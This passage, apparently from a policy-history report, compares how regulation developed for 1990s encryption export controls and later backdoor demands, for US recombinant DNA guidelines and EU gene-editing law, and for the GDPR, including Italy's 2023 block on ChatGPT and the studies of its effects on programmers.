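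The interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and only a fifth of the people Jarvis and Martin approached agreed to take part. One of them, Richard George of the NSA, disagreed with the rest and credited the court rulings and public anger about privacy. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's chief lawyer, accepted that industry's argument had won but doubted that it was sound. He recalled that nobody had looked closely at whether companies could have made escrow acceptable to foreign buyers, for example by keeping Turkish customers' keys in Turkey.

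### Weak encryption left in software

To comply with the 1990s rules, programmers had added "export" modes to the software that secures web connections, and many were still there in 2015. On 3 March that year, researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which Karthikeyan Bhargavan of the French research institute INRIA and colleagues had discovered. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening message so that it asked for export-grade encryption. If the website still offered this, and the browser had a bug that made it accept the weak key, the connection would use a 512-bit public key, which the attacker could break to read or change the traffic.

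Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers that still offered the weak mode. On the day of the announcement, they found it on 36.7 per cent of servers whose certificates browsers trusted, 26.3 per cent of all servers with encrypted web connections, and 9.6 per cent of those at the million most popular domain names. Most of the affected servers with trusted certificates seemed to belong to a few large companies that deliver web content for others, which helps explain why the share of trusted servers offering the weak mode soon fell to 6.5 per cent. The share among popular domains had fallen only to 8.5 per cent. *Attack of the week* (2015), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, listed the websites of the NSA and the White House among those affected, as well as the FBI's page for tips from the public.

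Logjam, which researchers announced that May, exploited a similar weakness in a different method of agreeing on keys. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself, so it affected all modern browsers. According to Darknet's *The Logjam Attack* (2015), 8.4 per cent of the top million domains were initially vulnerable. An attacker could do most of the calculation in advance for all servers that used the same 512-bit prime number. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that 82 per cent of vulnerable servers used one particular prime, so an attacker who had done the calculation once could attack about 7 per cent of the top million sites.

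These figures measure how many servers were exposed, and nobody knows how many people were attacked. The export rules were only part of the cause, since browser makers had introduced bugs and website operators had left obsolete settings on for fifteen years. But the weak modes existed because of the rules, which put people at risk who had nothing to do with foreign intelligence.

### Later demands for access

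The argument over government access resumed in 2014, when American police and intelligence officials objected to the strong encryption in new consumer products. *Doomed to Repeat History* (2015), from New America, a research group that favours strong encryption, drew lessons from the 1990s for the new dispute. In June 2015 the House of Representatives voted overwhelmingly to deny funds to any government attempt to require "backdoors", built-in ways of getting round encryption. Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015) compared the vote with the strong support in the late 1990s for a pro-encryption bill that never became law.

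In 2016 the FBI tried to force Apple to help it unlock an iPhone used by Syed Farook, one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple fought the demand in court. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* traced the dispute to the export controls and the Clipper chip. A more recent source of distrust was the revelation in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that the agency was secretly weakening commercial encryption. Jarvis and Martin suggest that companies then needed to show foreign customers that they were independent of the American government. The Apple case ended without a ruling on the main question because the FBI got into the phone with help from an outside party.

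In Britain, by contrast, the law lets the government serve a company with a secret "technical capability notice", which can require it to keep the ability to give investigators access to data. The government served one on Apple over Advanced Data Protection, an option that keeps the keys to a user's online storage on the user's devices, where Apple cannot reach them. Apple stopped offering the option to new British users in February 2025, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026). American politicians protested, including President Donald Trump, who compared the demand to something China would do. Britain later narrowed the demand to users in the United Kingdom, and *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple is challenging the narrower version too.

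On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases, officially confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the British government had served Apple with a secret encryption notice. The journalist Alexander Martin reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026) that the judges will consider in the first half of 2027 whether the notice is lawful. The government maintains that it is only asking Apple to keep an ability the company has long used to help the police, and that elected governments and judges, not technology companies, should make such decisions.

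### Distrust or a technical objection?

These later demands may have met resistance because the 1990s left behind a distrustful and experienced opposition. Another explanation is that the technical objection would have won anyway, because any access built for the police is also a weakness that others can exploit. Blaze leans towards the second explanation and argues that escrow would have failed even if the Clipper chip had worked perfectly. The technical objection does apply to every design, regardless of what happened in the 1990s.

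The objection that government access weakens security has not always persuaded governments. Jarvis and Martin think it played at most a minor part in the defeat of key escrow, since officials could accept some loss of security in return for access. The British government also knew the objection but still served its notice on Apple, and Apple withdrew the stronger protection. The Clinton administration changed course only after companies and foreign customers made the technical risk expensive.

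The case for a practised opposition is stronger, although Clipper did not create that opposition. Companies already objected to the export rules for commercial reasons. Clipper gave them a common cause with civil-liberties groups, and Baker considers that combination far more formidable than privacy groups alone. The events of 2015 fit this account, since a similar coalition formed and explicitly drew on the history of the 1990s. However, Snowden's disclosures alone could have produced much of the same distrust, and technology companies had become far richer and more powerful by then.

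The relaxation of export controls in 2000 may have mattered more than the flaws of the original policy. Jim Dempsey, a privacy advocate whom Jarvis and Martin interviewed, observes that inertia favoured the government in the 1990s, because limits stayed in place unless someone removed them. Once companies could export strong encryption, they built it into ordinary products, and inertia began to favour the companies. A government that wants access to encrypted data now has to take away protection that people already use.

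Evidence of harm from encryption was also thin for a long time. Blaze reports that in 2010 American police met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Baker thinks that criminals' use of strong encryption has since become a serious problem. If he is right, a new proposal would have a stronger case than Clipper had, but it would still have to overcome the commercial and technical objections. A better 1990s policy would have raised the export limit as computers improved and included no escrow scheme. It would probably have left websites with less weak code and earned officials more trust, but it probably would not have persuaded American companies to give the government a key.

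## Early rules on genetic engineering in the United States and Europe

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. The US government issued rules for experiments with this "recombinant DNA" in 1976, and within about five years it had exempted most of the work the rules covered. The European Community passed a law in 1990 on releasing and selling genetically modified organisms (GMOs). Its successor, the European Union, decided only in June 2026 to free many gene-edited plants from the rules that grew out of that law, and the change does not apply until July 2028. Much of this difference in speed arose because American officials could revise their rules without asking a legislature. The two sets of rules also governed different activities.

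### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The scientists who did the research were the first to restrict it. In July 1974 eleven American biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have, and the other attached genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. An altered bacterium might conceivably escape and spread an untreatable infection or even cancer, but nobody had evidence for or against this.

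In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that researchers should include containment in the design of every experiment and match its strictness to the estimated risk.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines and issued them on 23 June 1976. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest a level of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful working practices, to P4, a sealed facility of the kind that holds the deadliest germs. Researchers also had to use host bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Most chose K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium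 *E. coli*. NIH could enforce the guidelines only on research it funded. Johnson (1982) reports in a briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, that other federal agencies adopted them and that most companies complied voluntarily.

Critics have long complained that Asilomar left out the public and the wider risks. The organisers kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda, although *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that the American press was already debating human genetic engineering. *A Controversy On Tape* lists questions that were open at the time and that setting containment levels could not resolve, such as whether it was ethical to move genes between species at all.

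The narrow guest list probably also made the rules stricter than they needed to be. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, concedes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists should have consulted other disciplines. Specialists in infectious disease, in particular, knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

### The Cambridge moratorium

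On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard University's plan to build a recombinant DNA laboratory. A local newspaper had exposed the dispute over the plan, and the hall was overflowing. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, told the Harvard scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, because most people in the room were not experts. MIT's recording *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) includes the exchange.

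After another hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by four months. It also appointed a review board of residents, including a physician, a nurse and a former councillor.

The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 it unanimously found that the research could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that the Cambridge City Council then rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and adopted the board's recommendations. The council's ordinance required each institution to write a safety manual and train its staff, and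 set up a city committee to review the manuals.

Cambridge Day (2026) credits the debate with the biotechnology boom in the city's Kendall Square. Clear local rules may have reassured investors, but companies also had an obvious reason to settle near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The final vote is better evidence that the moratorium succeeded, because even Vellucci supported the ordinance after a board of laypeople had spent a hundred hours on a question that the scientists had tried to settle among themselves.

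### The federal bills of 1977 and 1978

Officials in Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York were also holding hearings, and Fredrickson feared that every city would adopt different rules. Harvard wanted federal control of the standards, largely because of its quarrel with Cambridge, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. A committee of federal agencies concluded that only a statute could extend the guidelines to all private laboratories.

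Members of Congress introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978. Some would have required licences for researchers and laboratories, and others would have stopped all the research until someone had assessed the risks. In February 1977 NIH invited leading scientists to read selected passages, including those setting out heavy penalties. Scientific organisations soon appealed to Congress to hold back. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill and a House bill, H.R. 11192, both cleared their committees, but neither reached a vote of the full chamber.

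The bills' severity gave scientists a reason to organise against them, and many of the people who had called for caution in 1974 now opposed writing it into law. In the same months, reassuring evidence was arriving about the K-12 strain of E. coli, and the bills' supporters disagreed over whether cities and states should be free to set stricter standards. Any of these could have stopped the bills. A much milder bill in 1980 would only have required laboratories outside the guidelines to notify the government of their work, and Congress ignored that too. By then NIH was already relaxing its own rules, so the more likely reason is that few legislators still saw a problem.

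### How NIH relaxed its rules

Fredrickson, NIH's director, had the authority to change the guidelines and thought within six months that they needed changing, but they stayed practically frozen for thirty months. NIH had promised frequent revision in the 1976 text but included no procedure for it, and investigators could not even alter an ongoing project without NIH's approval. Fredrickson counts the lack of a revision procedure among NIH's own mistakes.

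The advisory committee began a new draft in January 1977, consulted specialists in June and published a proposal in September. Hearings, environmental reviews and legal review by the health department took another 15 months. In May 1977, Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued to halt all recombinant DNA research, and another plaintiff sued to stop an experiment that would have measured the risk. In March 1978, a judge refused to block the experiment.

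The new guidelines took effect in January 1979 and included a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose a change, but the proposal had to be published in the government's official journal at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public. The director then decided. The health secretary also added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists.

| Revision | What it dropped |
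|---|---|
| January 1979 | Coverage of many experiments that NIH now judged harmless; some containment for others |
| January 1980 | Some containment for work with K-12; the duty of many K-12 researchers to notify NIH as well as their local committee |
| November 1980 | More containment and notification requirements |
| July 1981 | Coverage of most work with K-12, the strain in about 80 per cent of studies |
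| April 1982 | Outright prohibitions, in favour of advance review for certain experiments |

In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allen Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. They are still compulsory, and the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists the transfer of drug resistance, one of the dangers in the 1974 letter, among experiments that need NIH's approval in advance. In 2018 NIH proposed to remove the committee's role from the guidelines.

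### European rules for a technique

Europe's Directive 90/220 required companies to get approval before releasing or selling a GMO, which it defined by how someone had altered the organism's genes. The directive exempted plants bred by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, a method breeders had used for decades. Two plants that tolerated the same weedkiller could therefore face different rules. A compute threshold for AI has a similar weakness, since it classifies a model by how its developer made it rather than by what it can do.

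A company applied to one EU government for approval of a genetically modified (GMO) crop, but if any other government objected, all the member states had a say. In January 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, used its power to approve an insect-resistant maize that most governments had declined to support, and Austria and Luxembourg promptly banned it. The Commission grew reluctant to approve crops without most governments' support again. The EU approved no new GMO crops between October 1998 and May 2004, and in June 1999 five governments announced that they would block approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing.

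The EU tightened its law during the freeze, whereas NIH had loosened its rules. Directive 2001/18 replaced the 1990 law, required stricter risk assessment and limited each approval to ten years. Two regulations in 2003 added compulsory labelling and tracing. Legislators were responding to governments and consumers who distrusted the old rules, so they too were learning from experience. But the new directive still defined a GMO by the technique used to make it and exempted the older ways of causing mutations.

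In 2015 the EU tried to reduce the conflict by letting governments ban the cultivation of approved crops on their own territory. In *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified organisms* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld Italy's ban on an approved genetically modified maize after a farmer had planted it despite the ban.

CRISPR, a technology that scientists described in 2012, made the definition harder to apply. It lets them change DNA at a chosen place, and some of the resulting plants are identical to ones that nature or ordinary breeding could produce. French farming and environmental groups asked the courts whether the exemption for mutations covered such methods. In July 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that it did not cover methods that had appeared, or had mostly developed, since the 2001 directive. A plant with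 one small, deliberate edit therefore needed the same approval as a plant with a gene from another species, even though a plant with many random mutations from radiation needed none.

### The 2026 law on gene-edited plants

A European Commission study concluded in 2021 that the EU's GMO rules were not fit for gene-edited plants. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) repeats the study's reasons: the requirements could be disproportionate to the risk, and they were hard to enforce because a laboratory cannot always tell an edited plant from a conventional one.

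The regulation divides these plants into two categories. A category 1 plant is one that could also occur naturally or come from conventional breeding, and the law sets numerical limits for deciding this:

- Each edit may replace or insert at most 20 nucleotides, the units of DNA, or delete any number.
- A stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain at most three such edits.
- Breeders may also insert longer sequences from plants that could be crossed with the crop, as long as this does not interrupt one of its genes in a new way.
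- The total may not exceed 20 changes for each copy of the plant's genome. Bread wheat has six copies, so it could have up to 120.

Plants are exempt from the GMO rules once an authority has verified that they meet the criteria. Their seed must be labelled, but food made from them need not be, and organic farmers may not use them. All other edited plants fall into category 2. They still need approval and labelling, and governments may still ban their cultivation. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide also fall into category 2, however small the edit. EUbusiness' *EU final go ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* attributes this rule to the European Parliament.

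The EU has therefore only partly abandoned regulation by technique. The old law still covers plants with genes from species they could not breed with, as well as edited animals and microorganisms. Hungary's government objected that the categories depend on the number and type of genetic changes rather than on the plant's new traits and their risks. This criticism of category 1 is fair, apart from the two excluded traits.

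The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old rules cover edited plants. The European Commission has not yet finished the detailed rules for verifying that plants belong in category 1. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia has sued over the law in the Court of Justice, and a group including the German organic breeders Dottenfelder Bio-Saat has sued in the EU's General Court.

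According to SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports Slovakia, Slovakia's argument rests on the 2018 ruling that edited plants are GMOs. That argument looks weak by itself, because the court was interpreting a directive, which the EU's legislators can change, and the new law still calls the plants GMOs. An argument based on the EU's treaties or international obligations would be harder to dismiss. Austria has made one, saying that skipping risk assessment for category 1 plants violates the precautionary principle and the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the movement of GMOs.

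### Why Europe took longer

The NIH director could revise the American guidelines after one committee had met. The European Commission could update some technical annexes of the 2001 directive by itself, but not the list of exempt techniques. Changing that list required a new law, which the Commission had to propose and both the Parliament and the member governments had to accept.

EU governments barely approved the law. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2026) record that on 21 April six countries voted against it and three, including Germany, abstained. The 18 countries in favour had about 66 per cent of the EU's population and the law needed 65 per cent, so one more large country could have stopped it.

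Even so, the votes explain only part of the delay. Almost five years passed between the 2018 ruling and the Commission's proposal in July 2023, while the Commission carried out its study, consulted the public and assessed the likely effects. The legislators then took just under three years. NIH took two years to make its first revision, with no legislature involved. It moved much faster afterwards because that revision had created a quick way to make further changes. The Commission may also have been slow because it expected opposition, as William Coleman did over airbags, but we can't tell that from its timetable alone.

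Businesses built on the old rules gave opponents of change a practical grievance. By making shops label GM food, the EU had helped create a market for certified GM-free food. In *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), ARGE Gentechnik-frei, which represents Austrian companies in that market, welcomes Slovakia's lawsuit and complains that these companies face large hurdles now that most edited products will need no label or tracing. In *Slovakia considers legal action against EU deregulation of genetic engineering* (2026), VLOG, the German association behind a similar label, says it signed the letter urging Slovakia to sue. Pierson described this kind of policy feedback. These businesses did not stop the 2026 law, though organic farmers kept their ban on edited plants.

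American recombinant DNA rules created no comparable business, since nobody sold a product whose value depended on P3 containment. The scientists whose work the rules restricted also sat on the committee that could relax them. This made the rules easier to correct, but it would have been dangerous if the early fears had proved right.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Europe. The NIH guidelines governed experiments in closed laboratories, while the European directives governed what farmers planted and shops sold. Researchers could test fairly quickly whether K-12 survived in the gut, but a crop's effects on weeds and insects may take many seasons to appear. Shoppers also care more about what they eat than about which bacteria a laboratory uses. In 1986, as genetically engineered crops approached the American market, the US government decided to regulate them mainly under existing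 laws on food, pesticides and plant pests, and so avoided a separate statute that it might later have had to repeal.

### Mad cow disease, consumers and farms

Some of the European delay may have had little to do with the design of the rules. In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably infected people. The first large shipments of genetically modified soya reached Europe that autumn. The scandal helps explain why governments froze approvals in 1998, but it doesn't explain why the 1990 directive singled out genetic engineering, and it is a poor explanation for votes cast in 2026.

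Consumer attitudes lasted longer. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* attributes the near absence of GM crops in Europe to opposition from consumers and the market. GMWatch campaigns against genetic engineering, so it has a reason to prefer that explanation, but the explanation is plausible, and a more flexible law would not have made shoppers want the food. However, the rules and the attitudes affected each other. A special approval procedure and a compulsory label give shoppers the impression that there is something to avoid.

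Farm structure is a less convincing explanation. Austria fits the expectation that countries with many small or organic farms would resist gene editing, but Denmark voted for the law even though organic food has one of its largest market shares in the world there. Denmark also presided over the negotiations that produced the deal in December 2025, according to Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028* (2026).

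Britain is the best test of these explanations. It had the world's worst BSE outbreak and followed the same directives until it left the EU's rules at the end of 2020. Just over two years later, Parliament passed an act for England that treats edited plants much as category 1 does and provides a framework for animals. The *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from Defra, the British environment department, dates the detailed English regulations to 2025, three years before the EU's law will apply. So neither BSE nor the old directive prevented a quick change once a single legislature could make it. But the government at the time also wanted to show that leaving the EU had benefits, and the act does not apply in Scotland or Wales, where farmers still may not grow the new plants.

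## The GDPR and Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. It has applied since May 2018 and covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU, including those that train AI models on these people's data. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the GDPR to order OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, then restored it after making some changes. The Garante later fined the company, but a court annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. European legislators have learned from weaknesses in the GDPR's enforcement, while opponents of regulation in the United States cite the law as a warning. The EU is now negotiating changes to the GDPR.

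### What the law requires

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Businesses mostly rely on the person's consent, a contract with that person, or the company's "legitimate interest", provided the person's rights do not outweigh it. Companies must also tell people how they use their data and let them see, correct or delete it. Fines can reach 4 per cent of global revenue.

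Critics complain that websites now ask for consent so often that people click without reading. An older directive already made websites ask before storing cookies, the small files that track visitors, but the GDPR set a stricter standard for valid consent. Critics also say that the law is hardest on small firms, which need much the same legal advice as large ones but have less money to pay for it. Their other main complaint is about enforcement. In cross-border cases, a company deals with a "lead authority", the regulator of the country where it has its main European office. For many large American technology companies that country is Ireland, and campaigners and other regulators have long accused the Irish authority of being slow.

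### Apps, start-ups and websites

The largest estimates of harm concern phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new ones fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of the app market, it estimated that the law cut the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run. Much of that loss comes from apps that developers never built. Because nobody can reliably predict which apps will become popular, a drop in new apps also reduces the number of popular ones.

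In a 2022 response published by the University of Oxford, the computer scientists Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns objected that the study had no control group and probably overstated the number of exits. For example, if Google had removed low-quality apps around the time the GDPR took effect, the study would have counted their disappearance as an effect of the law. But a good control group is hard to find because the GDPR applied to any developer with European users.

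Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared venture capital investment in young technology firms in the EU with investment in the United States and elsewhere. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, EU firms made fewer deals and raised less money relative to firms elsewhere. The effect was much smaller between 2016, when the EU passed the law, and 2018. New firms and firms that depended on data had the largest declines.

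The size of the effect is much less certain. According to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*, an early version of the study found 17.6 per cent fewer deals and 39.6 per cent less money per deal. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, said that venture capital in EU technology firms had fallen by more than half. ITIF (2018) seems to have combined the two percentages to get that number. But the same early version also estimated directly that total funding fell by about 15 per cent, or $3.38 million a week from an average of $23.18 million for each country and type of technology. AdExchanger later reported that the published version found a 36 per cent fall. These figures are all relative to other countries, so an investment boom in America could account for part of them.

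American investors account for some of the change. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, by Jia, Jin and colleagues, found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after May 2018 and moved towards firms closer to home.

The GDPR may also have helped the largest technology companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside firms that provide websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Across more than 27,000 popular websites, use of these firms fell by 15 per cent soon after the law took effect. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google or Facebook, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. Both changes had largely faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

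Johnson's 2022 review, *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, found that most studies report harm to firms. It also warned that companies complied unevenly and that the law itself limits the data researchers can observe. Economists can count missing apps and deals, but the studies cannot put a value on the privacy people gain when a company doesn't collect their location history. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* notes that European apps became less intrusive, which was one of the law's aims. The research supports the complaint about new and small firms fairly well, but it cannot show that the GDPR did more harm than good.

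### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante's president issued an emergency order against OpenAI. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, set out its four findings:

- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data.
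- It had no proper legal ground for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13.

The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy while it investigated. The company responded by blocking the whole service there. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government but believed it was following the law, according to The Decoder (2023).

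OpenAI and the Garante met by video on 5 April, and six days later the Garante set its conditions for lifting the order. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training and let people object, including people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to correct false information about them, or delete their data if correction was technically impossible. It also had to ask users their age. It had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by the middle of May and submit a plan for verifying ages properly by the end of that month.

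The Garante lifted the block on 28 April, once OpenAI had met enough of the conditions. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, the company introduced a fuller privacy policy and an online opt-out form, and applied many of the changes across Europe. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that some of the new information also went to people outside Europe.

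The block led to these changes quickly, but it left the most serious finding unresolved. The Garante had said that OpenAI had no legal ground for training on personal data. Under its conditions, OpenAI only had to stop citing a contract as its ground for training on users' data and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead. The Garante also asked OpenAI to give people whose data it had taken from the web an explanation and a right to object. OpenAI did not have to retrain or withdraw any model.

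The emergency order was poorly suited to some of the problems it was meant to solve. A company can fix a missing privacy notice or opt-out form within weeks, and the Garante could have set a deadline first. But a threat alone might have achieved less, since OpenAI had no European office that the Garante could easily pressure.

### The effect on programmers

The block let economists study what happens when people suddenly lose a chatbot. The three main analyses use data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring or similar countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky released the first, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while the block was still in force. A year later they replaced it with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Bonabi, Bana and colleagues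 then studied a longer period in *Beyond Code* (2025).

| Study | Programmers | Period compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Two working days before and after | Releases of new software fell by about 50 per cent among users who listed an employer or other organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and after | No clear effect on overall output; less experienced users produced slightly more |
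| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, the block, and four weeks after | Output fell by 6.4 per cent, mainly among novices |

The 50 per cent figure is a poor measure of the harm the block did. Only about 2.4 per cent of these users released software on a given day, and the study found no clear change in their other work. Users who listed no organisation showed no effect, and releases had recovered by the third working day.

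The later studies differ on how the ban affected beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that people who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 10 per cent more likely to record some output in the first two working days without ChatGPT. They suggest that ChatGPT at the time gave faulty code and that beginners could not spot the faults. Bonabi and colleagues reply that a few days is too short to study, because software projects go through long cycles of design, writing and testing. Their own study covers a longer period, which is an advantage but also leaves more time for unrelated events in one country to affect the result. None of the studies had data on who used ChatGPT, and other AI tools for programmers remained available in Italy.

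Many Italians also bypassed the block. The 2023 study found that searches for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. Over the week, use of a hard-to-detect route into Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9 per cent. The block was too short to show whether these workarounds would have undermined it, as drivers' tampering undermined the seat-belt interlock.

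### The fine and the Court of Rome

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for training its models without first identifying a legal ground, failing to report the March 2023 data breach to the Garante, giving people too little information, not verifying ages, and not carrying out the information campaign as ordered. It also told OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign. OpenAI challenged the decision, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company guarantee the full amount.

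On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's November 2024 decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to decide the case by then. OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so each national regulator could act in its own country. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian order, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened its formal case.

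The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements completed before February 2024, and said it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. Under a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, a pending case should move to the new lead authority if no regulator has made a final decision. The Garante should therefore have handed over the whole case.

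PPC Land argues that the ruling exposes a structural weakness in European enforcement. A company under investigation can change its regulator by opening an office in another country, and the new regulator has to take over a case that another regulator built. This weakness comes from how the GDPR divides work between national authorities, and a more careful order in 2023 would not have fixed it.

The ruling did not take away the Garante's power to issue emergency orders, which it had already used again in January 2025 to restrict DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. But the annulled fine shows that it can be difficult to follow an emergency order with a lasting penalty.

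### Lessons for later laws

Some European legislators had already drawn a lesson from the lead-authority system. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, puts the European Commission in charge of supervising platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Member governments strengthened the Commission's role while negotiating the law, when complaints about Irish enforcement of the GDPR were common. This is good evidence of policy learning, because the change responds to a specific weakness of the GDPR, and the companies that disliked the GDPR had little reason to ask for a stronger regulator.

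Changing the GDPR's own procedure took longer. A regulation adopted in November 2025 normally gives the lead authority 15 months to investigate a cross-border case and prepare a decision, with up to 12 more for complicated cases. It keeps the lead-authority system and will apply from April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR began to apply.

The Italian case also led national regulators to work together on AI. In April 2023 the European Data Protection Board set up a task force on ChatGPT. In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the board issued an opinion on a question the Italian block had not settled. It said that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model on personal data, depending on the circumstances, which gave regulators a common starting point.

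Other countries' imitation of the GDPR is weaker evidence of learning. Brazil passed a law closely modelled on the GDPR in August 2018, only three months after the GDPR took effect, so Brazilian legislators can't have known how well it would work. They also had a commercial reason to copy it, because the GDPR makes it harder to send personal data to countries without comparable protection. California passed a privacy law in June 2018 but mostly let companies sell data unless people objected, whereas the GDPR would often require consent first.

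### A warning in American debates

American critics began to use the GDPR as a warning within months. In November 2018, ITIF published its figure on venture capital and said the research confirmed a widely held prediction that the law would hurt European firms. Pethokoukis (2022), of the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, cited the study of phone apps and called the GDPR's side effects "a caution flag" for American policymakers.

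Despite these arguments, about twenty American states had passed general privacy laws by 2025, most of them less strict than the GDPR. Congress considered national privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 but passed neither, largely because members disagreed about whether to override state laws and let individuals sue. The GDPR gave companies examples and statistics to cite against strict rules, which may have helped make the state laws milder. But companies would have opposed strict rules anyway, so it is hard to separate the GDPR's influence from that of ordinary lobbying.

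### The proposal to amend the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission expected it to save €5 billion by 2029. The amendments to the AI Act, a separate law, passed in 2026, but the GDPR changes were still under negotiation late that year. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, reduce cookie banners, and state in the law that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train AI.

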